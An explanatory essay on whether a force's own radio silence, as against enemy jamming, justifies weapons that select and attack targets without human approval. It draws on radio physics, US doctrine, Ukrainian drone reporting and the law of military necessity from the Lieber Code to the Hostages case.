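# Chosen radio silence and enemy jamming as reasons for letting weapons attack without human approval

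## What is emissions silence, and how does it differ from being jammed?

Emissions control (EMCON) is an order limiting a force's own radio, radar and other transmissions so that the enemy cannot detect or locate it. Jamming is enemy radio interference that stops a receiver from picking out the signal meant for it. Either one can cut an uncrewed aircraft off from its operators, and an armed aircraft may then reach its target when nobody can approve the attack. Armed forces give this as a reason for building weapons that can attack without human approval. Unlike jamming, which an enemy imposes, silence is a force's own choice. Whether it justifies such weapons as well as jamming does is a question of law, policy and ethics, and the answer depends partly on some simple facts about radio.

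### The link between aircraft and operators

An uncrewed aircraft and its ground station exchange signals over a data link. In *UAV Data-Links*, a paper for a 1999 NATO course, Rochus splits the traffic into three channels. The command uplink carries orders to the aircraft, such as to change course, turn the camera, or switch equipment on or off. The telemetry downlink returns the aircraft's status, and the video downlink returns what its cameras or radar pick up. On an armed aircraft the uplink also controls the payload, according to *Data Links Functions, Attributes and Latency*, a chapter of a university textbook. So if a person has to approve each attack, the picture and the request travel down and the approval travels up. Losing the downlink leaves the operator with nothing to judge, and losing the uplink stops the approval from reaching the aircraft.

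Rochus puts control data at around 100 bits per second and uncompressed video at over 100 million. Noise in a receiver grows in step with the data rate, so an order to stop is about the easiest message to get across a poor link, and live video about the hardest. Contact can also fail without any enemy action or order to stay silent, because the microwave links that most such aircraft use need a clear line of sight. Rochus estimates that an aircraft at 1,500 metres can cover 180 kilometres, but that even slightly hilly ground can cut this to under 100.

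### Why transmitting is dangerous

Anyone with a suitable receiver can pick up a radio transmission, and the physics favours the listener. A signal spreads as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. A radar depends on an echo, which spreads on the way out and again on the way back, so its strength falls with the fourth power. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Radio Detection And Ranging (RADAR) 1*, a course lesson, sets out the two formulas. For a one-way signal the received power is

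$$P_R = \frac{P_T\,G_T\,G_R\,\lambda^2}{(4\pi)^2R^2}$$

and for an echo it is

$$P_R = \frac{P_T\,G^2\,\sigma\,\lambda^2}{(4\pi)^3R^4}$$

where $P_T$ is the transmitted power, each $G$ measures how tightly an antenna concentrates its beam, $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $R$ is the distance and $\sigma$ is the target's apparent size on radar. Double the distance and the one-way signal drops to a quarter of its strength, while the echo drops to a sixteenth.

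The Academy works through the example of a B-52 bomber flying towards a one-kilowatt radar. The bomber carries a warning receiver, which only listens. This receiver needs a signal about 18 million times stronger than the radar's own receiver does. The bomber still detects the radar first, at 115 kilometres, while the radar detects the bomber at 99.

An enemy can detect an uncrewed aircraft by its transmissions. Video and status reports travel only one way to an enemy receiver, while a radar pulse must travel out and back, so the receiver may detect the aircraft from much further away than a radar could, especially if the aircraft is shaped to reflect very little. Several receivers can each take a bearing on the transmitter, and the bearings cross at its position. The U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023) ranks this kind of locating and targeting as the greatest threat to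 command communications at the tactical level. The people on the ground run the same risk. McGovern (2025), in *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield*, reports that Russian forces in Ukraine have used direction finding to identify drone control stations and then fire on them.

Radio silence gives the best protection against detection by radio, but forces can usually reduce their exposure without going completely silent. Rochus calculates that a video link spanning 100 kilometres in bad weather needs less than one watt with narrow-beam antennas, compared with 1.2 million watts with antennas that radiate in all directions. A listener outside the narrow beam receives very little of the signal. Keeping transmissions short also lowers the chance of interception. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Network Optional Warfare*, a US Navy research programme, combines radio silence with sparing use of channels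 that are hard to intercept, such as optical signals.

### Silence as an order

US doctrine treats emission control (EMCON) as a scale. The Army manual has five levels, and the commander chooses one to fit the situation. For each radio, radar or other emitter, the staff list what the unit may do at each level. The manual recommends the middle level, amber, as the baseline during operations, so a force in the field normally operates under some restriction. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association for the sea services, compares EMCON to a dimmer switch. At the lowest setting, a ship turns off its radars, radios, navigation beacons and satellite links. A less drastic setting leaves on only the commercial radar that thousands of civilian ships also carry, so that the warship blends in. In a group, one ship may radiate while the others stay dark and use its data.

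McGovern warns that stricter levels of emissions control leave leaders less able to direct movement, pass on changes or receive updates. He thinks strict levels suit defence and logistics, where decisions come less often, but that in a combined-arms offensive robust communications are probably worth the risk from enemy electronic warfare. His advice is for tank and cavalry units. The balance may be very different for an aircraft deep in hostile airspace, but someone still has to weigh the risk of transmitting against the loss of control.

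Because silence is planned, a force can also prepare for it. McGovern describes a 1988 exercise in Germany in which the US 1st Cavalry Division moved 4,534 vehicles more than 150 kilometres in 42 hours under "radio listening silence", with crews keeping their radios on but not transmitting. The division had rehearsed the move, and military police and staff teams controlled it from refuelling and repair halts. The naval article recommends agreeing in advance on windows in which a silent ship may briefly transmit. Under an older U.S. Army manual, *Tactical Single-Channel Radio Communications Techniques*, units keep listening silence as they approach an attack and lift it when the attack begins.

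All of these examples have people at both ends of the radio link. A tank crew under listening silence can look at a target and hold fire without asking anyone. This doctrine doesn't cover what an uncrewed aircraft under radio silence should do when it reaches the target area.

### What a jammer does

A jammer transmits noise or another unwanted signal on a receiver's frequency. The textbook *EW 102* stresses that jamming affects only the receiver. The jamming therefore has to reach the aircraft to block orders, and the ground station to block video. Its effect depends on how strong it is relative to the wanted signal at the receiving antenna.

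Both signals travel one way, so their relative strength at the aircraft depends largely on where the transmitters are. Suppose a ground station and a jammer have equal power and similar antennas, with the station 100 kilometres from the aircraft and the jammer 10 kilometres from it. Received power falls with the square of distance, so the jamming arrives 100 times stronger. The station can overcome this by moving closer until it reaches what Warrington (2022), in *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, calls "burn through", the point at which the wanted signal at the receiver matches or exceeds the jamming. Rochus estimates that a narrow-beam antenna weakens jamming by a factor of about 100 if it arrives just off the main beam, which would cancel the jammer's advantage in this example, and by more if it arrives from a wider angle. The Army manual lists other remedies, including more transmitter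 power, a relay station in between, a change of frequency and a different route such as a satellite.

Jamming can block the link between operators and aircraft in one direction only. If the enemy jams only the ground station's receiver, the operators lose the aircraft's video, but their orders still get through. This case is likely, since Rochus regards the wide-band video channel as generally the most vulnerable part of the link. If the enemy jams only the aircraft's receiver, the video still arrives but the orders don't, so the operators may watch an attack they cannot stop.

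The effects of jamming also vary in duration. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electromagnetic Spectrum Operations* (2020), the doctrine common to all the US services, says that degraded reception may last a few seconds or an entire operation, and that a skilled operator may work around it. Victims do not always know that jamming has begun. The Army manual describes "subtle" jamming, in which the receiver makes no unusual sound and everything appears normal, but friendly signals do not arrive.

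### Listen-only silence, full silence and jamming compared

In listen-only silence, a commander forbids an aircraft to transmit, but it can still receive orders, including an order to stop, because receiving reveals almost nothing to an enemy. In full silence, the aircraft neither sends nor receives. Commanders would usually go that far to protect the ground station, which has to transmit the orders and can draw artillery fire or a missile that homes on radio signals. Sending orders by satellite or from a distant transmitter reduces that danger. The naval article mentions one-way messages from shore as part of the older practice to which silent fleets would return.

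Rochus points out that the sender on a link without a return channel does not know whether a message arrived correctly. Headquarters can make correct reception more likely by repeating the order or by using error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that the receiver can repair damage by itself, but it still gets no confirmation. Subtle jamming makes the problem worse. The Army wrote its warning about such jamming for soldiers at a radio set, but an aircraft on listen-only silence seems more exposed to the same problem, because when no stop order comes, the aircraft cannot tell whether headquarters is content with the attack or a jammer has blocked the message. Headquarters could send a regular "still in contact" signal, but designers would then have to decide what the aircraft does when that signal stops.

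The table compares the three conditions. The comparison doesn't appear in any single manual, but follows from the radio principles and doctrine above.

| | Jamming | Full silence | Listen-only silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the loss? | The enemy | The aircraft's own side | The aircraft's own side |
| Did the force know in advance? | It may expect jamming, but not the exact time, place or effect | Yes, it wrote the silence into the plan | Yes, it wrote the silence into the plan |
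| Which direction fails? | Orders, video or both, depending on which receiver the jamming reaches | Both | Video, status and requests for approval; orders still arrive |
| Who can end it? | The enemy, or the force if it can overpower, avoid or destroy the jammer | The aircraft, at a time or on a condition that planners set before launch | The commander, by ordering the aircraft to transmit |
| How long does it last? | From seconds to a whole operation | As long as the plan lays down | Until the plan or a new order ends it |

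Emissions silence and jamming can occur together. If an enemy jams the receiver of an aircraft on listen-only silence, the aircraft is neither sending data nor able to receive commands. Jamming can also have the same effect on operators as silence. When an enemy jams only the downlink, operators can send commands but cannot see what the aircraft is doing, just as under listen-only silence. If the cause matters for justifying autonomy, it must therefore matter for some reason other than what the operators can do at that moment.

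### When a weapon counts as autonomous

US defence policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A weapon can lose contact with its operator without selecting its own target. A missile flying in silence to a building that an operator chose before launch cannot be contacted on the way. The pressure towards autonomy comes when the target can move or the attacker has to search for it, because the operator's choice then becomes outdated during the flight.

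An aircraft that flies itself does not necessarily choose what to attack. In *Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare*, published by the US National Defense University, Annett, Bitterman and Giordano (2026) distinguish automatic systems, which carry out a fixed response to a defined trigger, from remote systems, which people steer from a distance, and autonomous systems, which interpret their surroundings and select actions towards a programmed goal. Their use of "autonomous" is broader than the weapons definition, since it would cover an unarmed scout. They stress that one machine can combine all three kinds of function, and they worry that a commander may not know how a system will behave when communications fail. A commander who believes that a remotely controlled aircraft is autonomous will expect too much of it under jamming, and one who overlooks an aircraft's ability to select targets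 may not expect it to attack on its own.

### The launcher example

To illustrate the differences, suppose an air force sends an uncrewed jet to attack a mobile missile launcher. At 14:00 the operators see on live video that the launcher is parked beside an isolated farm, with no civilians nearby, and they approve an attack. Because launchers move, they instruct the jet to search the area around the farm and strike any launcher it finds. The jet can do this without further human approval, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. The operators do not see the target again before the jet arrives at 14:30. At 14:10 a bus full of families fleeing the fighting pulls in next to the launcher. At 14:20 a scout on a distant hill sees the bus and tells headquarters over a landline.

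In the jammed version, contact breaks at 14:00 because the enemy jams the receivers at both ends. Headquarters tries to call off the attack. The operators raise their power, change frequency and look for a relay aircraft. If none of these works within ten minutes, the order does not reach the jet.

In the fully silent version, there is no enemy interference. The planners instructed both ends to stop transmitting at 14:00 and the jet to switch off its receiver. Every radio works, but if headquarters transmitted an order at 14:21, the jet would not receive it. If the planners had included a listening window at 14:25, the order would have arrived in time. They wrote the plan before take-off, when nobody knew about the bus but anybody could have foreseen that civilians might turn up.

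In the listen-only version, the jet has stopped transmitting but its receiver is on. Headquarters sends the stop order at 14:21 and repeats it. The jet receives it and turns away but sends no acknowledgement, so headquarters may not learn for some time that the order worked.

That good outcome depends on the scout. Without it, the only camera pointing at the bus is on the jet, which has been ordered not to transmit. The operators could still send a stop order, but they would have no reason to. Unless the jet's software recognises the people and holds fire by itself, the attack goes ahead as it would under jamming. However, the jet's transmitter still works. Rochus notes that even a narrow-band short-wave link can carry a still picture, typically in more than ten seconds. One such picture would let a person decide whether to stop the attack, but the enemy might detect the signal.

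## Why do forces say that losing contact requires weapons to decide alone?

Armed forces and arms makers argue, in many forms, that an aircraft out of contact with its operators must be able to choose and attack targets by itself. It may have lost contact, or cut contact to hide from the enemy. If its target then drives away or a more important one appears, nobody can redirect it, and unless it can choose a target itself, it will come back having achieved nothing. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, accepted in April 2026 that this is the strongest operational case for removing people from the immediate decision.

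Jamming or radio silence makes it necessary for a weapon to decide alone only if contact is really gone, the target has moved since a person last saw it, and the force has no other remedy. Most of the evidence on these points comes from the war in Ukraine, and nearly all of it is about jamming.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

A New York Times report, reposted as *Ukranian Drones* (2026), describes an attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Ukrainian soldiers had seen signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both. For the third attempt, another pilot flew a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He and his navigator checked the camera image against a digital map, agreed on one side of a building as the target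 and locked the drone onto it. The signal failed during the descent, but the drone kept correcting its heading and speed and exploded against the wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone inside.

In target lock, also called terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio and marks an object on the video. Onboard software, often running on a computer as cheap as a Raspberry Pi, then tracks that object and steers the drone towards it. If jamming later blocks the video or the commands, the attack continues. By the summer of 2025, the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had extended the distance at which its module can take over, from 400 to 2,000 metres.

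A small drone flying at its top speed of about 110 kilometres an hour covers 2,000 metres in just over a minute, so the pilot's choice is about a minute old when the drone hits, compared with half an hour in the launcher example. Under the US definitions such a drone would normally count as semi-autonomous, because an operator has selected the individual target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026) that the lock is useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. He stresses that people still play a significant part in every system now in service, above all in choosing the target.

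A drone can also lose its link at that point without jamming, for example when it drops below the line of sight. The Hornet, an attack drone that communicates through a Starlink antenna, can lose contact with its satellites in a steep dive. Designers can foresee this kind of loss, which results from neither enemy action nor a commander's order.

### Where the hit rates come from

In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. This often-repeated figure means that one or two drones are often enough for a task that would otherwise take eight or nine. The drone counts are consistent with the success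 rates, which imply an average of five to ten drones per hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it.

Bondar's figure draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in a high number. It counts landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success. It also does not separate how much of the improvement comes from the software making up for a broken link and how much from it making up for an unskilled pilot. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, published in April 2026, still used the previous year's hit rates. Dir.bg's *Военните AI дронове на Ерик Шмид постигат 70% успеваемост в Украйна*, a Bulgarian summary of the Times reporting, gives a separate figure for the Bumblebee of over 70 percent direct hits, but does not identify who counted them.

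The best-documented test dates from September 2026. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, pick up the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six companies hit it at least twice and passed. Each made very few flights, however, and the ministry does not mention any jamming during the test.

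A year earlier, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (2025) carried a warning that such drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks. The Times reporter had already watched a NORDA drone repeatedly chase down a moving car that summer, but in daylight, at low speed, and with no other traffic to confuse the software. A captain in the Ukrainian National Guard told him that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. This fits with the high hit rates if the software is mainly replacing a bad link or a novice pilot. In that case, it would be a good way to deal with jamming but would give little reason to remove an experienced pilot whose link still works.

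Ukraine now uses the technique widely. In 2024 it bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, while building almost two million drones in all. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules, and the ministry says successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold between January and September 2026. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes them attacking Russian supply lines. The low price helps explain the spread. One company's guidance module costs $50 to $100, according to The Decoder, and a complete drone with that module costs $448, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine just put AI into its FPV drones*, only slightly more than an ordinary drone.

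### Software that picks the target

The full claim is that the weapon must choose what to attack, which goes much further than letting it finish an attack that a person chose. Some Russian drones seem to choose their own targets. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U, a strike drone that identifies and selects its own targets, near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and a newer model, the Geran-4, also finds and strikes targets by itself.

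Analysts are unsure whether to call the V2U fully autonomous. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Bondar and Matt Mande write that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out the whole sequence alone, though the V2U comes closest. A few pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Neither account includes how often the V2U picks the wrong target, so the drone is evidence that Russia wants such a weapon, but not that it works well.

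Other designs fall in between. The Ukrainian company X-Drone has trained software to find and hit a fixed target, such as an oil tank, without a pilot. In a trial described in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, but it relied on a map that people had drawn. Ukraine says that some of the drones that hit Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI after losing their signal. According to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*, the software both found and struck the targets, whereas El HuffPost reports that the drones only continued towards them. The difference matters for the legal category, but less for the risk to civilians, because the planners knew they were sending the drones to military airfields.

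An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) expects the operator to guide a drone to the right area and the drone to then search there alone, even if contact fails. He is warier of sending a drone 200 kilometres by itself, because a fault on the way could make it endanger civilians or friendly troops.

His two cases correspond roughly to jamming and silence. Russian forces put jammers around valuable targets such as command bunkers and artillery, and mount them on tanks and rocket launchers. A small drone therefore often loses its link late, after a person has seen the target. An aircraft avoiding detection would stop transmitting much earlier, as soon as enemy receivers might pick it up. More time would then pass between a person's last view of the target and the attack, and the pressure to let software search would be greater. Chosen silence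 would therefore call for more autonomy than jamming usually does. This is an inference from where jammers and receivers are placed, and the fighting in Ukraine has not tested it.

The Ukrainian reporting mentions radio silence only in passing. Dir.bg mentions Russian analysts who think these drones can operate in complete radio silence. It also describes a camera-based positioning module from the company Vermeer that uses no GPS and emits no radio signals. Dir.bg gives resistance to jamming as the advantage and doesn't mention hiding the drone.

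### The case for a stealthy carrier aircraft

Radio silence should matter more for a large aircraft that has to survive for hours inside enemy air defences. *The Legal and Moral Problems of Autonomous Strike Aircraft* (Majumdar, 2014) argued for such an aircraft. The US Navy was then planning UCLASS, an uncrewed carrier aircraft for surveillance and strike that a person would supervise. Some senior officials instead wanted a stealthy bomber that could reach deep into defended territory.

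Majumdar argues that Chinese anti-ship missiles may force US carriers to stay more than 1,000 nautical miles from the coast. Existing stealth aircraft may lack the range to attack from there, and new low-frequency radars can track them. The Navy might therefore need a long-range uncrewed aircraft that is hard to see on radar from any direction. Russia or China would certainly attack its data links, so it would have to be able to release weapons without asking an operator for consent. A recently retired Navy official told him that full autonomy might be the only effective way to operate such an aircraft against an enemy of that strength.

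Majumdar sees no practical difference between sending the aircraft against a bunker or factory and firing a Tomahawk cruise missile, which flies to a target that people programmed into it. An air-defence battery that appears unexpectedly during the flight is a harder case, because the software would have to identify the battery and choose to attack it. He points out that pilots already depend on their aircraft's computer for such identifications, and that the US had developed missiles that search an area by themselves, such as Tacit Rainbow, which circled over a set zone until it detected an enemy radar. For the near future, he would limit autonomous attacks to fixed targets and obviously military ones, such as missile sites or tank columns in open country.

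Majumdar bases his argument for autonomy entirely on enemy attacks on the communications links. He treats stealth separately, as protection against radar, and does not add that a stealthy aircraft might have to stop transmitting to remain hidden. Stealth doctrine covers an aircraft's own emissions as well as its shape (Kostis, 2025). An aircraft that sends live video to ask for permission to attack undoes part of what its shape achieves. Majumdar could easily add this point, and his conclusion would then hold even without enemy jamming, but it would rest on the force's own choice of tactics.

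The Navy cut the programme back to a refuelling aircraft instead of building the bomber (Defense Industry Daily, *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray*).

### What US officials give as the reason

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, analysts expect autonomous weapons to allow operations where communications are "degraded" or "denied". Those words usually refer to enemy interference, though an order to stay silent might just fit them. A 2016 study by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, refers explicitly to adversaries who will jam, spoof or destroy communications, in a passage quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

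Forces would have reasons to want more autonomy in weapons even with perfect radio links. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed that the US is developing weapons that attack without human approval, but they have said it may have to if its competitors do. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and a single strike with a small drone can require a team of three to six people.

The weapon in US service closest to Majumdar's scenario is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which US bombers have carried since 2018. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the programme with the Navy in 2009 to develop a missile that could find a ship despite electronic warfare, with less help from reconnaissance aircraft, network links and GPS. In a 2013 test off California, which the New York Times described the following year, a bomber crew directed the missile at first. Halfway to the target, the missile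 broke off contact, then picked out one of three ships and hit it. The Pentagon classes the missile as semi-autonomous because people decide before launch what it should attack.

The designers planned the break in contact in that test, as they would for a silent attack, and nobody was jamming the missile. LRASM also finds ships with an infrared camera and a receiver that detects their radio and radar signals, so it can search without emitting radar signals that would warn them. The design thus suits radio silence, although DARPA justified it by citing electronic warfare.

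The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets intended to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, by General Atomics and Anduril, first flew in 2025. Air Force officials have said that a person will still authorise the use of lethal force. In a demonstration in October 2025, an F-22 pilot commanded a different uncrewed jet, an MQ-20, from a tablet in the cockpit. Having a person nearby to give orders reduces reliance on a long link to a distant ground station, but it does not settle what the jet may do if the short link also fails.

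None of these public statements gives the aircraft's own radio silence as a reason for autonomy. Secrecy may partly explain this, since a force has little to gain by revealing when its aircraft stop transmitting. It is also easier to justify a weapon as a response to an enemy's actions.

### A thin link instead of none

The argument that losing contact requires weapons to decide alone leaves out very limited contact, which designers can also plan for. DARPA's CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) developed software that lets groups of drones work together where interference makes remote piloting impossible. Atherton's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare* quotes Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, as saying that DARPA told developers to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. Scharre says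 that is enough, in principle, for a snapshot of a military object about every other second.

At that rate each picture has about 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, enough for a small and rather coarse photograph. The uncompressed video in Rochus's figures needs at least 2,000 times as much data per second. Compressing the video would narrow that gap, but drones can still keep the slower link working through more jamming, or run it at lower power so that an enemy has to be closer to detect it.

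Atherton describes DARPA's CODE programme as changing the human's job from pilot to supervisor. A supervisor who sees one snapshot before each attack can still approve or refuse it. But CODE was designed not to depend on the supervisor. In flight tests in Arizona in 2018, its drones followed the mission plan without live human direction when communications failed. A force using CODE could therefore require a human reply before the drones release weapons, or let them attack without one.

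A hiding aircraft could use the same low-bandwidth link to send a single picture, as in the launcher example, and wait for an answer. It would transmit close to the target, where enemy receivers are probably most numerous, but for a few seconds instead of hours.

### Other ways to meet the need

The simplest alternative is for people to choose the target before launch. The weapon then needs no link that an enemy could jam or detect, but this works only if the target stays where it was. If the target moves slowly, a force can send corrections that the weapon receives without replying. Later versions of the Tomahawk can receive a new target by satellite during flight, and an aircraft that listens without transmitting could do the same if satellites or scouts were watching the target.

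Directional links offer some protection against both threats. Rochus's calculations in the previous section show how much power a narrow beam saves and how strongly it weakens jamming from the side. F-35 fighters already exchange data with each other through narrow beams. But each antenna has to stay pointed at a moving partner, and the partners need a clear line between them, which often means using a relay aircraft or a satellite.

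A fibre-optic drone unwinds a cable behind it that carries commands and video, so there is no radio signal to jam or intercept. Both sides in Ukraine adopted these drones to get round jamming, although War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, notes that countermeasures are already in development. Distance is the main limit, and a jet flying hundreds of kilometres cannot trail a cable. In October 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, noted reports of Russian fibre-optic drones that act as relays for other drones and extend their range to as much as 60 kilometres. If the relay passes signals on by radio, that part of the link can be jammed.

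A crew flying nearby can also control an uncrewed aircraft. If a fighter controls an uncrewed jet from 20 kilometres away, instead of a ground station doing so from 200, it needs only a hundredth of the power with the same antennas, and an enemy receiver has to be ten times closer to pick up the signal. Majumdar wrote that autonomy might be the only option in such airspace unless the aircraft had people on board. Flying there endangers the crew and those who may have to rescue them. When Iran shot down a US F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

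The table sets out what each measure does.

| Measure | Against jamming | Against detection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the target before launch | Works | Works | Only suits targets that stay put |
| Lock on before the link fails | Works if the link lasts until then | Little help, since the drone sends video until then | About $50–100 per small drone for a cheap module |
| Thin link with occasional pictures | Helps | Helps | Coarse pictures and a short signal near the target |
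| One-way orders to a silent aircraft | No help | Works for the aircraft; the sender must be far away or hidden | Needs another source of information about the target |
| Narrow-beam link | Helps unless the jammer is near the beam | Helps unless the listener is near the beam | Steered antennas and a clear line of sight |
| Fibre-optic cable | Works | No radio signal to detect | Range of tens of kilometres |
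| Crewed aircraft nearby | Helps | Helps | Danger to the crew |

The need for a weapon that selects its own target is therefore greatest when the target is mobile and far inside defended territory, and the force is unwilling to risk a crew or even a brief transmission. Even then, the force could program the aircraft to turn back if nobody has confirmed the target, just as forces call off attacks by crewed aircraft for lack of information. Giving up the attack would matter little if the target were an ordinary truck, but could do great harm if it were a mobile launcher about to fire on a city. In that case, a commander might also accept the risk of sending a picture.

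## What does military necessity allow, and can a force plead a need it created?

In the law of war, military necessity allows measures needed to defeat the enemy, provided that law does not forbid them. This is narrower than what forces usually mean when they call autonomy necessary, which is that some missions would fail without it. A force that breaks a rule protecting civilians therefore cannot excuse itself by showing that it had lost contact with its aircraft, whether an enemy jammed the link or a commander ordered silence.

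The cause of the lost contact can still matter under rules that leave room for military judgement. It would also matter if a force could not legally plead a difficulty it had created. Lawyers have developed that idea mainly outside the law of war, in rules about states that break treaties and people who commit crimes.

### From the Lieber Code to the Hostages case

The modern definition of military necessity goes back to the American Civil War. In April 1863, President Lincoln issued *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, a code by the jurist Francis Lieber. Article 14 limits military necessity to measures that are "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and also lawful. An army therefore may not do something merely because it would help, or do something unlawful even if nothing else would work.

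Lieber's list of what necessity permits also includes, in Article 15, obstructing the enemy's communications and deceiving the enemy without breaking faith. Lieber was writing in the age of the telegraph, but jamming obstructs communications too, and going silent to hide aircraft is a mild form of deception. Neither jamming nor going silent is therefore wrong in itself.

Article 19 comes closer to the problem of radio silence. It says commanders should warn the enemy before a bombardment so that civilians can leave, but may omit the warning because "Surprise may be a necessity." Lieber could let commanders put secrecy ahead of this protection for civilians because he had written the duty to apply only "whenever admissible". Article 16 bans poison and torture to extort confessions without any such allowance.

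Many German writers before the First World War held that the laws of war lose their force in cases of extreme necessity, a doctrine known as *Kriegsraison*. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual recounts the doctrine's history in a chapter reprinted in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a course reader. The German chancellor appealed to military necessity when Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. The American statesman Elihu Root objected in 1921 that each army would be the only judge of its own necessity and could ignore any rule that got in its way.

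In 1948 a US military tribunal at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine that military necessity can justify breaking the laws of war. The ruling came in the Hostages case, the trial of Wilhelm List and other German generals. Troops under List's command had killed thousands of people in Yugoslavia and Greece in reprisal for attacks by others. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reproduces the judges' answer to the generals' plea: "Military necessity or expediency do not justify a violation of positive rules."

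Like an air force that has lost contact, List lacked the means to do his task lawfully, because he had too few troops to control the territory. He repeatedly asked for more, but the High Command refused and demanded harsher measures against the population. The tribunal held that a commander must follow the rules even if he loses a battle or the war as a result. If he had too few troops, he could limit his operations or withdraw.

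The German side had created this shortage, and the judges noted that it was using terror as a substitute for troops. But they did not base their decision on who had caused the shortage. By their reasoning, a commander who had lost his reinforcements to an enemy attack would also have had to do less or leave. A force that cannot attack lawfully without contact would likewise have to call off the attack, whoever cut the contact. This is an inference from a case about hostages, but the judges stated the principle in general terms.

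Lothar Rendulic, another defendant, won an acquittal on a charge where the rule itself made an exception for necessity. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid an army to destroy enemy property unless the necessities of war urgently require it. In late 1944, while retreating from Finland, his army destroyed housing, bridges and ports across the Norwegian province of Finnmark to hinder a Soviet pursuit. The pursuit never came in the strength he expected, and the judges accepted that, in hindsight, the danger had not existed. They acquitted him because he could honestly have concluded that it did from what he knew at the time, when extreme cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible.

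### What the US manual allows

The Department of Defense Law of War Manual keeps both parts of Lieber's definition. According to the Manual, necessity can't override the rules because states already took military needs into account when they wrote them. The idea is older than Lieber. In 1785 the United States and Prussia agreed that war could not suspend the articles of their treaty on wartime conduct, because those articles were written for war.

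Murphy (2018) accepts some of the criticism that the Manual is often broad and imprecise, but finds it explicit on this point. The armed forces also have to apply the rule. Rules of engagement, which tell troops when and against whom they may use force, can be stricter than the law of war but never looser. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "stupid rules of engagement". Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) linked the remark to the weakening, over the previous year, of posts and procedures meant to ensure compliance with the law. A defense secretary can relax rules of engagement only within the limits of the law of war, and he cannot use military necessity to exceed those limits.

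Some rules allow for military needs. An army may destroy enemy property only if the necessities of war imperatively demand it, and it need take only feasible precautions to protect civilians. The Department warns commanders against confusing necessity with convenience in such cases. It cites General Eisenhower's December 1943 memorandum on historical monuments in Italy, in which he observed that people sometimes said "military necessity" when they meant military or even personal convenience. His warning would apply to a force that routinely orders radio silence without considering whether transmitting on that particular mission would endanger anything.

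Lawyers disagree about whether a commander must judge necessity by the immediate circumstances or may also consider the wider war. Nils Melzer, then a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, wrote in 2009 that military necessity and humanity together permit only what is actually necessary in the prevailing circumstances. The Department rejects this and allows commanders to consider what would win the war quickly, because a narrower view could prolong the fighting. The Department's view makes silence easier to defend. Under Melzer's approach, a commander would have to show that this aircraft needed to stay silent on this flight, but under the Department's he could also argue that a single transmission might show the enemy how to find the rest of the fleet. Neither view lets him attack civilians or cause them excessive harm.

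### The bus beside the launcher

In the launcher example, a bus full of families is parked beside the target by the time the jet arrives. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets, so the jet may aim at the launcher but not at the bus. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to reduce the danger to civilians. All of these duties still apply when the enemy is jamming the link or the planners have ordered silence.

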